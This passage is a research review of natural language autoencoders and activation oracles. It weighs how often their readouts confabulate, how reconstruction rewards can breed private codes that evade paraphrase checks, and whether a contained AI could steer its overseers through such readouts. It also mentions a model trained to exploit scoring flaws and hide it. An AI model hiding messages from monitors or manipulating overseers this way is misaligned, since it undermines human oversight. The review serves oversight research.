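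Those percentages come from automated judges that had only the source text to compare the claims with, so a correct claim about the model's reasoning could count as unsupported because the text didn't mention it. The percentages therefore don't measure how often claims about the model were false. The two groups also studied different models with different judges, which may explain why one found a flat rate and the other a rising one.

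The same texts were still very useful for some purposes. When another model had to pick the true continuation of a passage from ten candidates, using only the released NLAs' text, it was right 97% to 99% of the time. Lek and colleagues also used pairs of sentences such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the judge questions such as who lent the book. After the worked examples, the judge typically gave the correct answer about two to three times as much probability when it read the NLA text for the right sentence as when it read the text for the other. A few hundred steps of reinforcement learning raised this to between three and eleven times.

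One of their examples suggests how text can become more useful and less accurate at once. A passage gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly indicated that the passage gave someone's real name, but it offered several wrong names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The invented surnames sound a little like the right one, and they may have helped the reconstructor find the right region of activations. If so, the reward would have reinforced them.

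### Identifying an activation and describing it

Denamganaï tested whether NLA text could describe an activation well enough to identify it and still be wrong about what it represents, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B and real conversations with chatbots. A large trial with human readers wasn't practical, so the test used the NLA's reconstructor instead. The reconstructor rebuilt each activation from its description, and the description's score was how closely the rebuilt activation matched the direction of the original.

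The first experiment compared the NLA's own account of each activation, which Denamganaï calls the true account, with eight accounts of activations from other conversations. The NLA's own account correctly identified its activation in all 320 comparisons, across 40 conversations.

In the second experiment, another language model rewrote the true account so that one claim became false and nearly everything else stayed the same. In one case, the rewrite described a user's question about trademark compliance as one about copyright compliance. The true account now won only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval ran from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with guessing. Changing two or four claims instead of one didn't clearly raise the true account's win rate, which stayed between 56% and 64%.

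Denamganaï attributes the failure to how the reconstructor responds to wording. An account of a different conversation moved the rebuilt activation about 24 degrees further from the original, but a false claim moved it only 0.06 degrees further on average. Light rewording that kept every claim intact moved it 1.78 degrees. Rewording true claims therefore worsened the reconstruction far more than introducing a false claim in nearly the same words.

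The reconstructor's usual score was faintly sensitive to truth. The original account beat accounts with a false claim slightly more often than it beat accounts in which Denamganaï had swapped single words without deliberately making a claim false. Against the latter, it won about half the time in six versions of the test. Reading the reconstructor's output differently might extract more information. A small trained classifier distinguished original accounts from reworded ones 90% of the time, compared with 53% for the usual score, but Denamganaï had not yet tried it on accounts with false claims.

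The experiment favoured the NLA in two ways. The reconstructor had trained alongside the verbaliser, and it could compare each account with the actual activation, which no human reader can do. The design may also have made the NLA look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's own account was true, yet Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from the released NLA for the same Qwen model lacked support in the source. If the claim that the rewriter changed was already false, the experiment compared two false accounts, and a result near 50% would be unsurprising.

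The study also covers only one trained NLA and only claims about the conversation. Anyone with the transcript could check whether the user had asked about trademarks or copyright. There is no such record for checking claims about what a model plans or intends, and the study doesn't show whether the NLA is more or less accurate on them. If it were equally accurate, its readouts would change an overseer's mind very little. The overseer in the release example might think it equally likely that the model admitted its failure out of honesty or because it recognised a test. A readout that picks the right explanation 60% of the time would then raise the favoured one only from 50% to 60%.

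Šekrst and Geld reach a similar conclusion through a philosophical argument. They imagine an explanation that says a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then claims that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, the reconstruction score would be just as high without the claim about softening bad news, or with a false claim whose wording affects the reconstructor in the same way. They call an explanation faithful only if the state does what the explanation describes, and they argue that a reconstruction score can't establish this.

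Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that truth affects the reconstruction score. When they deleted single claims from NLA texts, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that removing false claims related to the passage also did more damage than removing unrelated false ones, as one would expect if the score depends on closeness of subject and not on truth. All the deleted claims were about the passage, so the experiment didn't test any explanation of what a state does.

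The argument shows that a good score doesn't guarantee a true explanation, not that NLA explanations are usually false. An activation may well encode what the model is about to do, and a true account of that would then help the reconstructor. Šekrst and Geld accept that such wording can affect the result. Anthropic advises treating NLA text as a source of hypotheses and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld's more serious practical point is that this works well for ordinary behaviour, but independent evidence is hardest to find for hidden goals and strategic deception, where the tool is most needed. They propose that researchers test a sample of explanations by intervening in the model, report claims about a state's purpose separately from claims that only identify it, and demand stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

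### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues tried to reduce confabulation by changing what the reconstructor has to do. In an ordinary NLA it makes one best guess, so its score depends only on the average of the activations that fit the text. For activations of length 1, the lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is that average and ‖μ‖ is its length.

Suppose that an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), which correspond to right, left, up and down. Without a description, the best estimate of the activation is the average, (0, 0). The description "horizontal" provides one bit of information by ruling out up and down, but the average of right and left is still (0, 0). The verbaliser's description is true and useful, yet it does not reduce the error of the estimate.

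Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the text and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. Suppose the true activation points right and the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.5), equally close to right and up. If the description is "horizontal", the reconstructor can rule out up, so it makes a smaller error and the verbaliser earns a higher reward. Training repeats this at many levels of noise.

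Flow-NLA's text was about as useful as that of ordinary NLAs, and a smaller share of its claims contradicted the source or lacked support in it:

| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | New NLA with the usual reward | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | not released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Writing faults also became less common; for the Qwen model, they fell from 1.63 per text with the usual reward to 0.99. But most of Flow-NLA's claims still lacked support, and the new reward still favours any text that helps predict the activation, whether or not it is true. Lek and colleagues also note that technical differences between their training runs make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new reward. They don't claim that Flow-NLA's explanations are faithful.

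### Asking an activation a question

An NLA's description covers whatever its verbaliser happens to include. An activation oracle is a verbaliser trained to answer a researcher's questions about an activation, such as whether the model knows it is being evaluated. It grew out of the question-answering approach of Pan and colleagues. An oracle suits an overseer with one specific worry, but training it requires questions with known answers, which are scarce for a model's private states.

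A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks a user is Russian can give a plausible reply without finding anything about Russia in the activation. An NLA gets no such hint, so an unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question raised or lowered scores by up to 10%. An oracle asked to explain one answer in a safety test confidently invented an irrelevant story about a memorable brand name. The researchers had trained the oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

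Even a correct answer may reveal nothing about the model's internals. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) define privileged information as what someone can learn from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They re-examined a common test in which a verbaliser receives activations from a text about, say, a country and has to name that country's currency. They gave an ordinary copy of the model the same questions, with the original text instead of the activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary copy and a verbaliser trained by Pan and colleagues' method both averaged 64%. For Ministral 8B, the ordinary copy scored 68% and the verbaliser 61%. A verbaliser could therefore pass this test by working out what the text was about and answering from general knowledge.

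To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues made up people with invented countries, foods and games, and trained only the model under study on their biographies. The verbalisers scored zero on every category. In another version, the people had real nationalities and foods, in combinations their names wouldn't suggest. The verbalisers gave the stereotypical answers more often than the ones the model had learned. The researchers then trained only the verbaliser on the biographies. A faithful verbaliser should have found nothing in the model under study, but the one trained by Pan and colleagues' method gave the answers from the biographies 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the category.

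These experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and did not include NLAs. Other evidence is more favourable to verbalisers. Denamganaï cites work by Karvonen and colleagues in which activation oracles recovered secrets that a model had learned in training but never mentioned in its conversations. But an NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study, so the two share nearly all their knowledge, and it is hard to tell whose knowledge a text reflects.

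This difficulty affects one of the most impressive NLA results. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of those flaws. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA for this model on ordinary text only, yet the NLA's output sometimes named the Oxford study, even when the prompt was a general question about hidden goals. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered model, so it inherited the same information and could have supplied the name itself.

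A comparison between layers suggests the activations contributed too. NLAs reading a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the flawed scoring system. NLAs reading a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the scoring system behind them. If the verbaliser had relied only on inherited knowledge, the choice of layer should have made little difference.

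## Can a model's own message get into a plain-language readout?

To persuade its overseers through an NLA, a contained model would have to get its message into text that another network writes. That text can also contain material unrelated to the contained model, so an overseer needs to know where a sentence came from before treating it as a message from the model.

### Where a sentence could come from

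Suppose the paragraph in the release example includes the words "wants to give an honest report". The contained model's activation may have encoded such a wish, and only then could the words be a message from the model. The verbaliser began as a copy of the contained model, so it could instead have produced the words from the knowledge or writing tendencies it started with. It could also have learned the phrase from its worked examples, which a third model wrote.

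Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the examples, has more influence than its small role suggests. The style of its examples, short paragraphs with bold headings, lasted throughout the verbaliser's training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also admit that their prompt "leads the witness" by asking Opus what another model is thinking. Instead of conversations, they mostly used ordinary text, which contains no assistant whose thoughts Opus might try to guess. They hoped this would make any bias less harmful, but didn't study it carefully.

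In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) studied a Qwen model and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the examples. A different model is less likely to share the studied model's habits, though it adds habits of its own.

### Planting an opinion in the examples

The researchers who trained the plausible and implausible NLAs described earlier also tested whether the writer of the examples could plant an opinion. They ended every example with a line based on a saying of the Roman senator Cato the Elder: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Qwen almost certainly doesn't hold this opinion, so any mention of it would have come from the examples.

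After learning from the examples, the verbaliser added the sentence to every description. Reinforcement learning then removed it completely in fewer than 100 iterations, or 12% of that stage of training. The researchers think this happened because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens. A sentence that appears every time carries no information, so it takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

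In a second test, Claude expressed a love of Carthage through metaphors in the examples, which should have made it harder to separate from the useful content. Training also removed nearly all of this, and the few remaining mentions of Carthage showed no fondness for the city.

These results are reassuring about an example writer that repeats one opinion everywhere, but much less so about a message that varies with the activation. If Claude had praised Carthage only in passages about ships, the praise would have helped the reconstructor recognise those passages, so training would have rewarded it to some extent. Similarly, if the contained model represented a message in its own activations, the reconstructor would have to rebuild that message too, and the reward would favour putting it into words.

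False statements in the examples were also harder to remove than references to Carthage. The researchers suggest two explanations for how the NLA that learned from implausible examples still reconstructed activations so well. The reconstructor may have needed only a few true details, especially about the last token. Or it may have learned to use a regular relationship between the false claims and the passage, which would make the claims a kind of code.

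### Why shared origin worries critics

A private code is wording that carries information other than its ordinary meaning from the verbaliser to the reconstructor. Šekrst and Geld point out that the description takes the place of the compressed code in an ordinary autoencoder.

Denamganaï compares the verbaliser and reconstructor to the sender and receiver in one of the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games, where a signal means whatever the two have settled on. The verbaliser trains with the reconstructor as its receiver, but a human overseer then has to interpret its messages.

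A code could develop without anyone intending it. Suppose the reconstructor happens to produce slightly better activations for legal texts when a description contains the word "indeed". The verbaliser then gets a little more reward for using "indeed" in those descriptions, so it uses the word more often. The reconstructor learns to rely on the word more, which raises the reward again. Eventually both networks use "indeed" as a signal for legal text, although a person reading the description would see no particular meaning in it.

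One critic of the NLA paper argued in a forum comment that this is more dangerous because the studied model, the verbaliser and the reconstructor are all versions of Claude, so they may share associations that people lack. In the critic's hypothetical example, an unnecessary adjective in the second sentence of a description comes to stand for a secret desire to kill everyone. The reconstructor would rebuild the activation well, but the description would look harmless to the overseer.

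Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden information by rewriting descriptions and giving the new versions to the reconstructor. A code that depends on particular words should stop working when the words change. Paraphrasing the text, reordering its points and translating it into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or condensing the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, and this loss may have grown late in training. But both of these rewrites also removed content, which would have lowered the FVE even without a code. The researchers found little evidence of a code, although they expect that enough training would probably produce one.

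An outside check on the released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B gave a similar result. Denamganaï used a model that took no part in the NLA's training to rewrite the NLA's descriptions without changing their meaning. This did 2.1% as much damage as substituting the description of a different conversation. However, the rewriting model also belongs to the Qwen2.5 family, so it could have preserved associations that those models share.

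Editing the words provides some of the best evidence that they have their ordinary meaning. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's text mentioned that rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference between the two to Claude's activation, Claude most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, but a person could predict its effect from the English words, which would be very surprising if the text were mainly a private code.

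The critic proposed making paraphrase part of training. Several unrelated models would reword each description before it reached the reconstructor, so a code based on wording would earn no reward. The critic acknowledged that the verbaliser might instead learn to hide information in the meaning of its sentences, which a paraphrase would preserve. The paraphrase test would then no longer be a useful check.

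### Private codes in invented stories

Codes of that kind have appeared in small experiments. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 120,000 stories built from a template, so the facts of every story were known. In one version, each story had a character, a place, an object, an activity and something the character found at the end. Dingeto read the activation after the model had processed the first three details but before it reached the other two. An accurate description could therefore report the character, place and object, but the activity and what the character found would have to be guesses.

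Dingeto then trained a verbaliser and a reconstructor in the standard way and tested which words the reconstruction depended on. The method is to replace one claim with a false alternative and measure the change in the reconstruction score:

drop = score of the original text − score of the edited text,

where a score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if the drop exceeds a chosen threshold, which was 0.05 in the following example.

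| Part of the story | Correct word | Verbaliser's word | Drop when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity (not yet read) | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending (not yet read) | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The whole description scored 0.94, yet the three words that mattered to the reconstruction were all false. A person would conclude that Mia was carrying a mirror, but the word "mirror" helped the reconstructor recover the activation, whatever it stood for. The word "paint" is even stranger, because the model hadn't reached the activity yet, so its activation couldn't have contained one. The word must have carried some other information between the two networks.

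A paraphrase test could miss such a code. Changing "carrying a mirror" to "holding a looking glass" keeps the false claim, so the reconstructor may still get the signal. Dingeto instead swapped in a reconstructor that was not trained on this verbaliser's text. The share of words in the coded parts of the stories that were grounded fell from between 53% and 89% with the original reconstructor to between 8% and 23% with the independent one. True claims stayed grounded after the swap, so the new reconstructor was not just worse overall. Another version, trained on differently phrased descriptions, gave much the same result.

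Codes developed in all five standard runs, three with these stories and two with marketplace stories. In the coded parts, the share of grounded words exceeded the share of true words by 30 to 80 percentage points. Nobody rewarded the networks for secrecy, and Dingeto attributes no intention to them. The studied model's parameters stayed fixed, so it did not help develop the codes.

These models wrote stories with only 6 to 20 possible words for each part, which probably makes it easier for two networks to develop a code than in open-ended English. The experiments show that the standard method can produce codes, but not how common codes are in NLAs for large models.

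### What a released verbaliser's score depends on

Dingeto also tested 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. The NLA's descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at the same threshold of 0.05. A looser threshold gave 4.2% and a stricter one 1.6%. Another editing model, which often changed more than the intended claim, had inflated the grounded share about sevenfold, so the edits had to be precise.

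Dingeto regards 2% as a lower bound. The test isn't very sensitive, and in one check it recovered only 28% of the topics that the activations did encode. A claim can also be true without being grounded, as "Mia" was in the story. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 98% of the claims were false.

The reconstructor seems to have relied on the general subject of the text. Descriptions kept 89% of the score when paraphrased in full and 37% when their words were shuffled, but only 4% when Dingeto masked the content words, leaving mostly grammatical ones. Probes also recovered general subjects from single activations about three times as well as specific facts. Dingeto concludes that most of the missing details weren't in the activations to begin with.

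The released NLA therefore had a different problem from the one in the stories. Most of its specific claims looked like filler, with no sign that they were coded signals. However, Dingeto reports swapping in an independent reconstructor only for the story models, so the released NLA's false claims could still serve as signals that paraphrasing would miss.

Filler matters for persuasion too. The sentence about Carthage disappeared because it took up space, but a false detail can replace a true one of the same length. If the reconstruction hardly depends on that detail, the reward barely favours one version over the other. The verbaliser's inherited knowledge and worked examples can then determine what an overseer reads.

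### Training the model to be easier to read

Dingeto tried two repairs, and both failed. One trained the studied model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions, which erased details that probes could previously read. The other rewarded the verbaliser for grounded claims. The verbaliser learned to merge and rearrange sentences in ways that raised the reward, but a separate test found no increase in grounded claims.

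The repair that worked better is called RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. It leaves the verbaliser's method alone and changes how developers train the model under study. They attach simple predictors to its activations, each of which must recover a fact chosen in advance, and add the predictors' errors to the usual training loss:

total loss = next-word loss + w × predictor loss.

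The weight w sets how much readability counts. Because the predictors are simple, the model can reduce their errors only by storing the chosen facts in a form that is easy to read. Dingeto then tests the result with new probes and a new verbaliser, in case the model has merely adapted to the original predictors.

On the story models, new verbalisers output the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in five runs. In exchange, the models' next-word loss rose by 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits of information), a negligible loss of predictive ability.

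Results were more mixed on Pythia-160M, a published language model. Dingeto trained it to keep 64 chosen words readable, which raised its loss by about 0.01 nats, too little to distinguish from zero. New probes then ranked an activation from text containing a given word above one from text without it 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for a version trained without RECAP. Of the words that a new verbaliser reported as being in the text, 44% were there, up from 6%. But the gap between grounded and true words narrowed only from 42 percentage points to 33, so much of the misleading wording remained.

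An overseer with a RECAP-trained model would therefore do better to trust the probe than the plain-language description. Dingeto also found that a dishonest editor could write false descriptions that still scored well for reconstruction, though probes on the RECAP model usually detected the false ones.

The protection gave no advantage on words that Dingeto hadn't chosen, and most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. Applying them at every tenth step preserved most of the gain. Developers can't add RECAP to a finished model without more training. Even when RECAP works, it shows what an activation stores, and a model could still base its behaviour on information stored elsewhere.

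The hardest part for a contained model would be choosing the facts. A computer can check whether a passage contains the word "compass", so a predictor for that is easy to train. The overseer most wants to know whether a model intends to deceive, but nobody has a comparable record of that.

### What can pass from the model to the page

A code can hide information from overseers or give a misleading description a high score, but it can't persuade people who don't understand it. To persuade them, a message needs a meaning they can read, which would survive a paraphrase, a French translation or a new reconstructor. Passing the tests for codes is therefore no evidence that a readout is free of persuasion.

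Specific content can get from a model's activations into readable text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines 12 models that researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The paper used verbalisers made for the original models, which had never learned the secrets. The verbalisers' text stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. The verbalisers couldn't have inherited knowledge of the secrets, but they could have worked out some of the words from the fine-tuned models' hints.

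Bazzani and Mossing provide evidence against that alternative. They used an NLA for Qwen3-8B on 20 similar models and found that the secret word appeared in the NLA's text far more often at the start of the model's reply, before the model had written a hint, than anywhere else. They also added vectors for 58 concepts to the original model's activations and checked whether the NLA's text mentioned those concepts. The NLA got better at mentioning them for most of its training, so learning to reconstruct activations also made it better at passing on what the researchers had added.

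In both experiments, however, the model under study did not control what the overseer read. The readouts revealed secret words that the model had been trained to conceal, and researchers chose the added concepts. To send a message, a model would have to put the right idea into its activations by itself, at the layer and tokens the team happens to examine. The copying experiments suggest that models can put simple concepts into their activations when asked. Neither Bazzani and Mossing nor *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* tested whether a model could use that ability to control what an NLA writes.

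The verbaliser's mistakes could also distort a detailed appeal. Lek and colleagues found that an NLA garbled a singer's name, and an NLA that makes such errors would be a poor way to send a precise claim about a rival laboratory. NLAs convey broad themes more reliably. If a model can influence a reader through an NLA at all, a general impression of distress or honesty seems more likely to reach the reader than an argument.

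Quotation is a simpler route, because a verbaliser sometimes repeats text the model has just read or written. Bazzani and Mossing trained one version that received activations from 12 neighbouring tokens. It copied 11.2 tokens in a row from the source on average, compared with 2.8 for their standard NLA. They mainly worried that copying could help the reconstructor without telling a reader anything about the model's state. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the source instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full NLA. They found no sign in their other tests that this was yet a major problem.

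The NLA could also copy an appeal from the model's reply into its readout. An overseer who has the transcript can recognise the quotation, which gives them no new evidence. Someone who reads only the NLA's text could mistake it for a finding about the model's internal state.

The evidence on codes is therefore much stronger than the evidence on deliberate persuasion, which none of these experiments tested. But a readout can affect people even if the contained model sent no message. The NLA's sentence about a scenario "designed to manipulate me" sounds like a complaint from Claude, and a reader might feel sympathy for it even if the verbaliser added the word "me".

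## Do people believe readouts too readily?

A misleading readout does little harm if the overseer gives it no weight. There is no known experiment in which people decided whether to release an AI system based on a probe score, an attribution graph or an NLA's text. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people used explanations to judge simpler models or a language model's answers.

### Charts that people trusted without understanding

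In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use tools that chart how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. The models used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted common faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, so the charts showed a sudden jump in predicted income at 38.

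Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. Another noticed it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they hadn't ignored the content. But they were about as confident in the explanations as the other group, and about as willing to deploy the model. Across both groups, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready for deployment than not.

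When asked about the charts for individual predictions, only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the scores measured. Those with more experience of machine learning tended to be less willing to deploy the model, which is mildly encouraging for a laboratory with expert overseers. However, the study used small models of tabular data, and the participants' answers had no consequences.

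### An explanation that left out race

*How do I fool you?* (2019) tested whether an explanation could make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model to advise judges on bail by predicting which defendants would flee or commit another crime. It used race and gender, which law students had said it should ignore, and left out the two facts they most wanted it to consider: previous time in jail and failures to appear in court.

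The researchers showed 41 law students either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each explanation matched at least 97% of the model's predictions. Among students who saw the actual rules, 9.1% trusted the model, compared with 88% of those who saw an explanation that left out race and gender and included the two facts the students wanted.

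An explanation can match a model's predictions and still be wrong about which facts the model uses, because facts about people are often correlated. Suppose two facts about each defendant, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The rules "risky if x₁ ≥ 0" and "risky if x₂ ≥ 0" then give identical predictions, so an explanation based on x₁ fits a model based on x₂ perfectly while naming the wrong fact. An NLA's reconstruction score has a similar weakness, since a description can score well without being true.

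Only about ten students saw each version, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Six other students could ask for further explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. This suggests that people are harder to mislead when they can ask their own questions, but six students are too few to be sure.

Lakkaraju and Bastani asked the students what would reassure them before designing the misleading explanation. A contained model would have to guess what its overseers want to see, then produce it through a tool that someone else built. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to false reassurance, but it didn't test whether a model could provide it.

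### Explanations in words

More recent studies use language models, although their participants read text that a model wrote, not readouts of its internals. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each problem came with an AI's answer, which was right four times and wrong four times. Participants earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly. There were five groups of 25, and each group saw something different alongside the answers:

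| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures only partly support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so the reasoning seems to have helped them. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, but only by about four percentage points. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so both that rise and the seven-point drop with two-sided arguments could easily be chance.

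More worryingly, when participants in the same study said the reasoning text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they said the text hadn't helped, they accepted only 35.6% of answers and judged 66.7% correctly. Participants' sense of understanding was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

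In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied which mistakes readers notice. Each of 800 participants read one AI-written chain of reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and short story was morally acceptable. Some chains were sound, while in others the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound chains, so removing a step raised the rate by about 24 percentage points. An attribution graph that omits part of the computation is similar to a chain with a missing step. If the graph in the release example left out the model's recognition of a test, the overseer would see a diagram with nothing obviously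 wrong.

Trust in the system correlated strongly with agreement with its verdict (0.82). A confident tone reduced readers' odds of reporting an error by about 40% but didn't increase their stated trust in the system. Asking overseers how much they trust a readout might therefore miss an effect on how carefully they read it. But Park and colleagues' participants weren't especially credulous. They gave even the sound chains an average trust rating of only 3.23 out of 7, and gave chains with invented details 2.22.

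Presentation can also affect trust more than quality does. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants chose which of two AI responses they trusted more, and many preferred the worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. This is a problem for NLA text, which is often detailed and wrong. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 people learned to predict an image classifier's decisions. Uninformative explanations made their predictions less accurate, which suggests that a bad explanation can be worse than none.

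Readers can also misunderstand how a text relates to the process that produced it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports that readers misidentify which steps of a model's reasoning depend on which earlier steps. The paper counts a step as depending on an earlier one if removing the earlier step changes the later one. An overseer who assembles a series of NLA texts into a story could make the same mistake even if each text were accurate.

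A few studies have given people tools that display a language model's internal features, but their purpose was not to measure how readily people believe a false readout. *ConceptViz* (2025) asked 12 computer science students to try such a tool and assessed how useful and usable it was. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants spent two hours learning a similar tool and using it to investigate a text classifier's predictions and errors.

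### What AI persuasion achieves in conversation

An AI that can talk freely is now very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated.

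Elite debaters, including four world champions, researched the topics beforehand and could win cash prizes. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

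The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplied. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

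Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who audit AI systems among those an AI with harmful goals might try to persuade. But their participants were members of the public discussing policy, and the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to an AI. An overseer, by contrast, knows where a readout comes from and has reason to be suspicious.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline might offer little protection in a release decision, because a laboratory could decide within days of seeing the readouts.

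### What a readout lacks

A readout's short length alone wouldn't prevent it from persuading people. In the experiment, the AI limited to human-length messages averaged 6.4 turns of about 55 words each, or roughly 350 words per conversation, and shifted opinions by nearly 10 points. An NLA text of 500 tokens is about as long, at roughly 375 words. But that AI had several advantages that a contained model would lack if a readout were its only channel.

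In a conversation, the AI could see each objection and answer it. The NLA's text is fixed before the overseer reads it, so the AI would have to anticipate objections. If the overseer requests more readouts, the exchange becomes more like a dialogue, but the AI can respond only if it learns what the overseer asked.

The AI also learned about each person from their replies, whereas a contained model may only be able to guess about its overseer. This may be less of a handicap than it seems, because the evidence on personalised persuasion is mixed, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes in its review. One study found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were much more effective, while a large 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and others found only small benefits and identified factual detail as more important.

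The contained model's greatest handicap is probably that it doesn't control the wording. The AI in the conversations chose every claim it made, whereas the verbaliser chooses an NLA's words. False claims can persuade as well as true ones, so details that the verbaliser invents might still influence a reader. But there is no reason to expect those details to favour the contained model's goals unless the model can choose them.

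No known experiment has tested whether a model can deliberately persuade people through a readout. One of the closest is *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), in which 1,192 people rated whether news headlines were true before and after an AI classified them, with or without an explanation. The researchers had GPT-3, a much older model than today's, write both honest and deceptive explanations, and the deceptive ones were more convincing. But GPT-3 wrote them directly and on instruction, so the experiment did not test whether a model could get such a message through an interpretability tool.

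### Does a readout seem more honest than a statement?

A contained AI might influence its overseers more easily through a readout than through conversation, because people know that a speaker can lie but may think of a readout as involuntary, like a blood test. Amodei's comparison with a brain scan encourages this view. An overseer who would dismiss "I want to give an honest report" if the model said it might believe the same words in an NLA's text, even though the verbaliser could have invented them or the model could have shaped the activation behind them.

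None of the studies described here tested this. One of Kaur and colleagues' participants gave a similar reason for trusting a tool: "It's very transparent, and that makes me trust it more." Palod and colleagues' results point slightly the other way. Participants said the model's reasoning text helped them understand how it reached its answer 56.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% for an argument that another model wrote afterwards. If people gave extra credit to whatever came more directly from the model's own process, the reasoning text should have scored higher, though it may have scored lower because it was harder to read.

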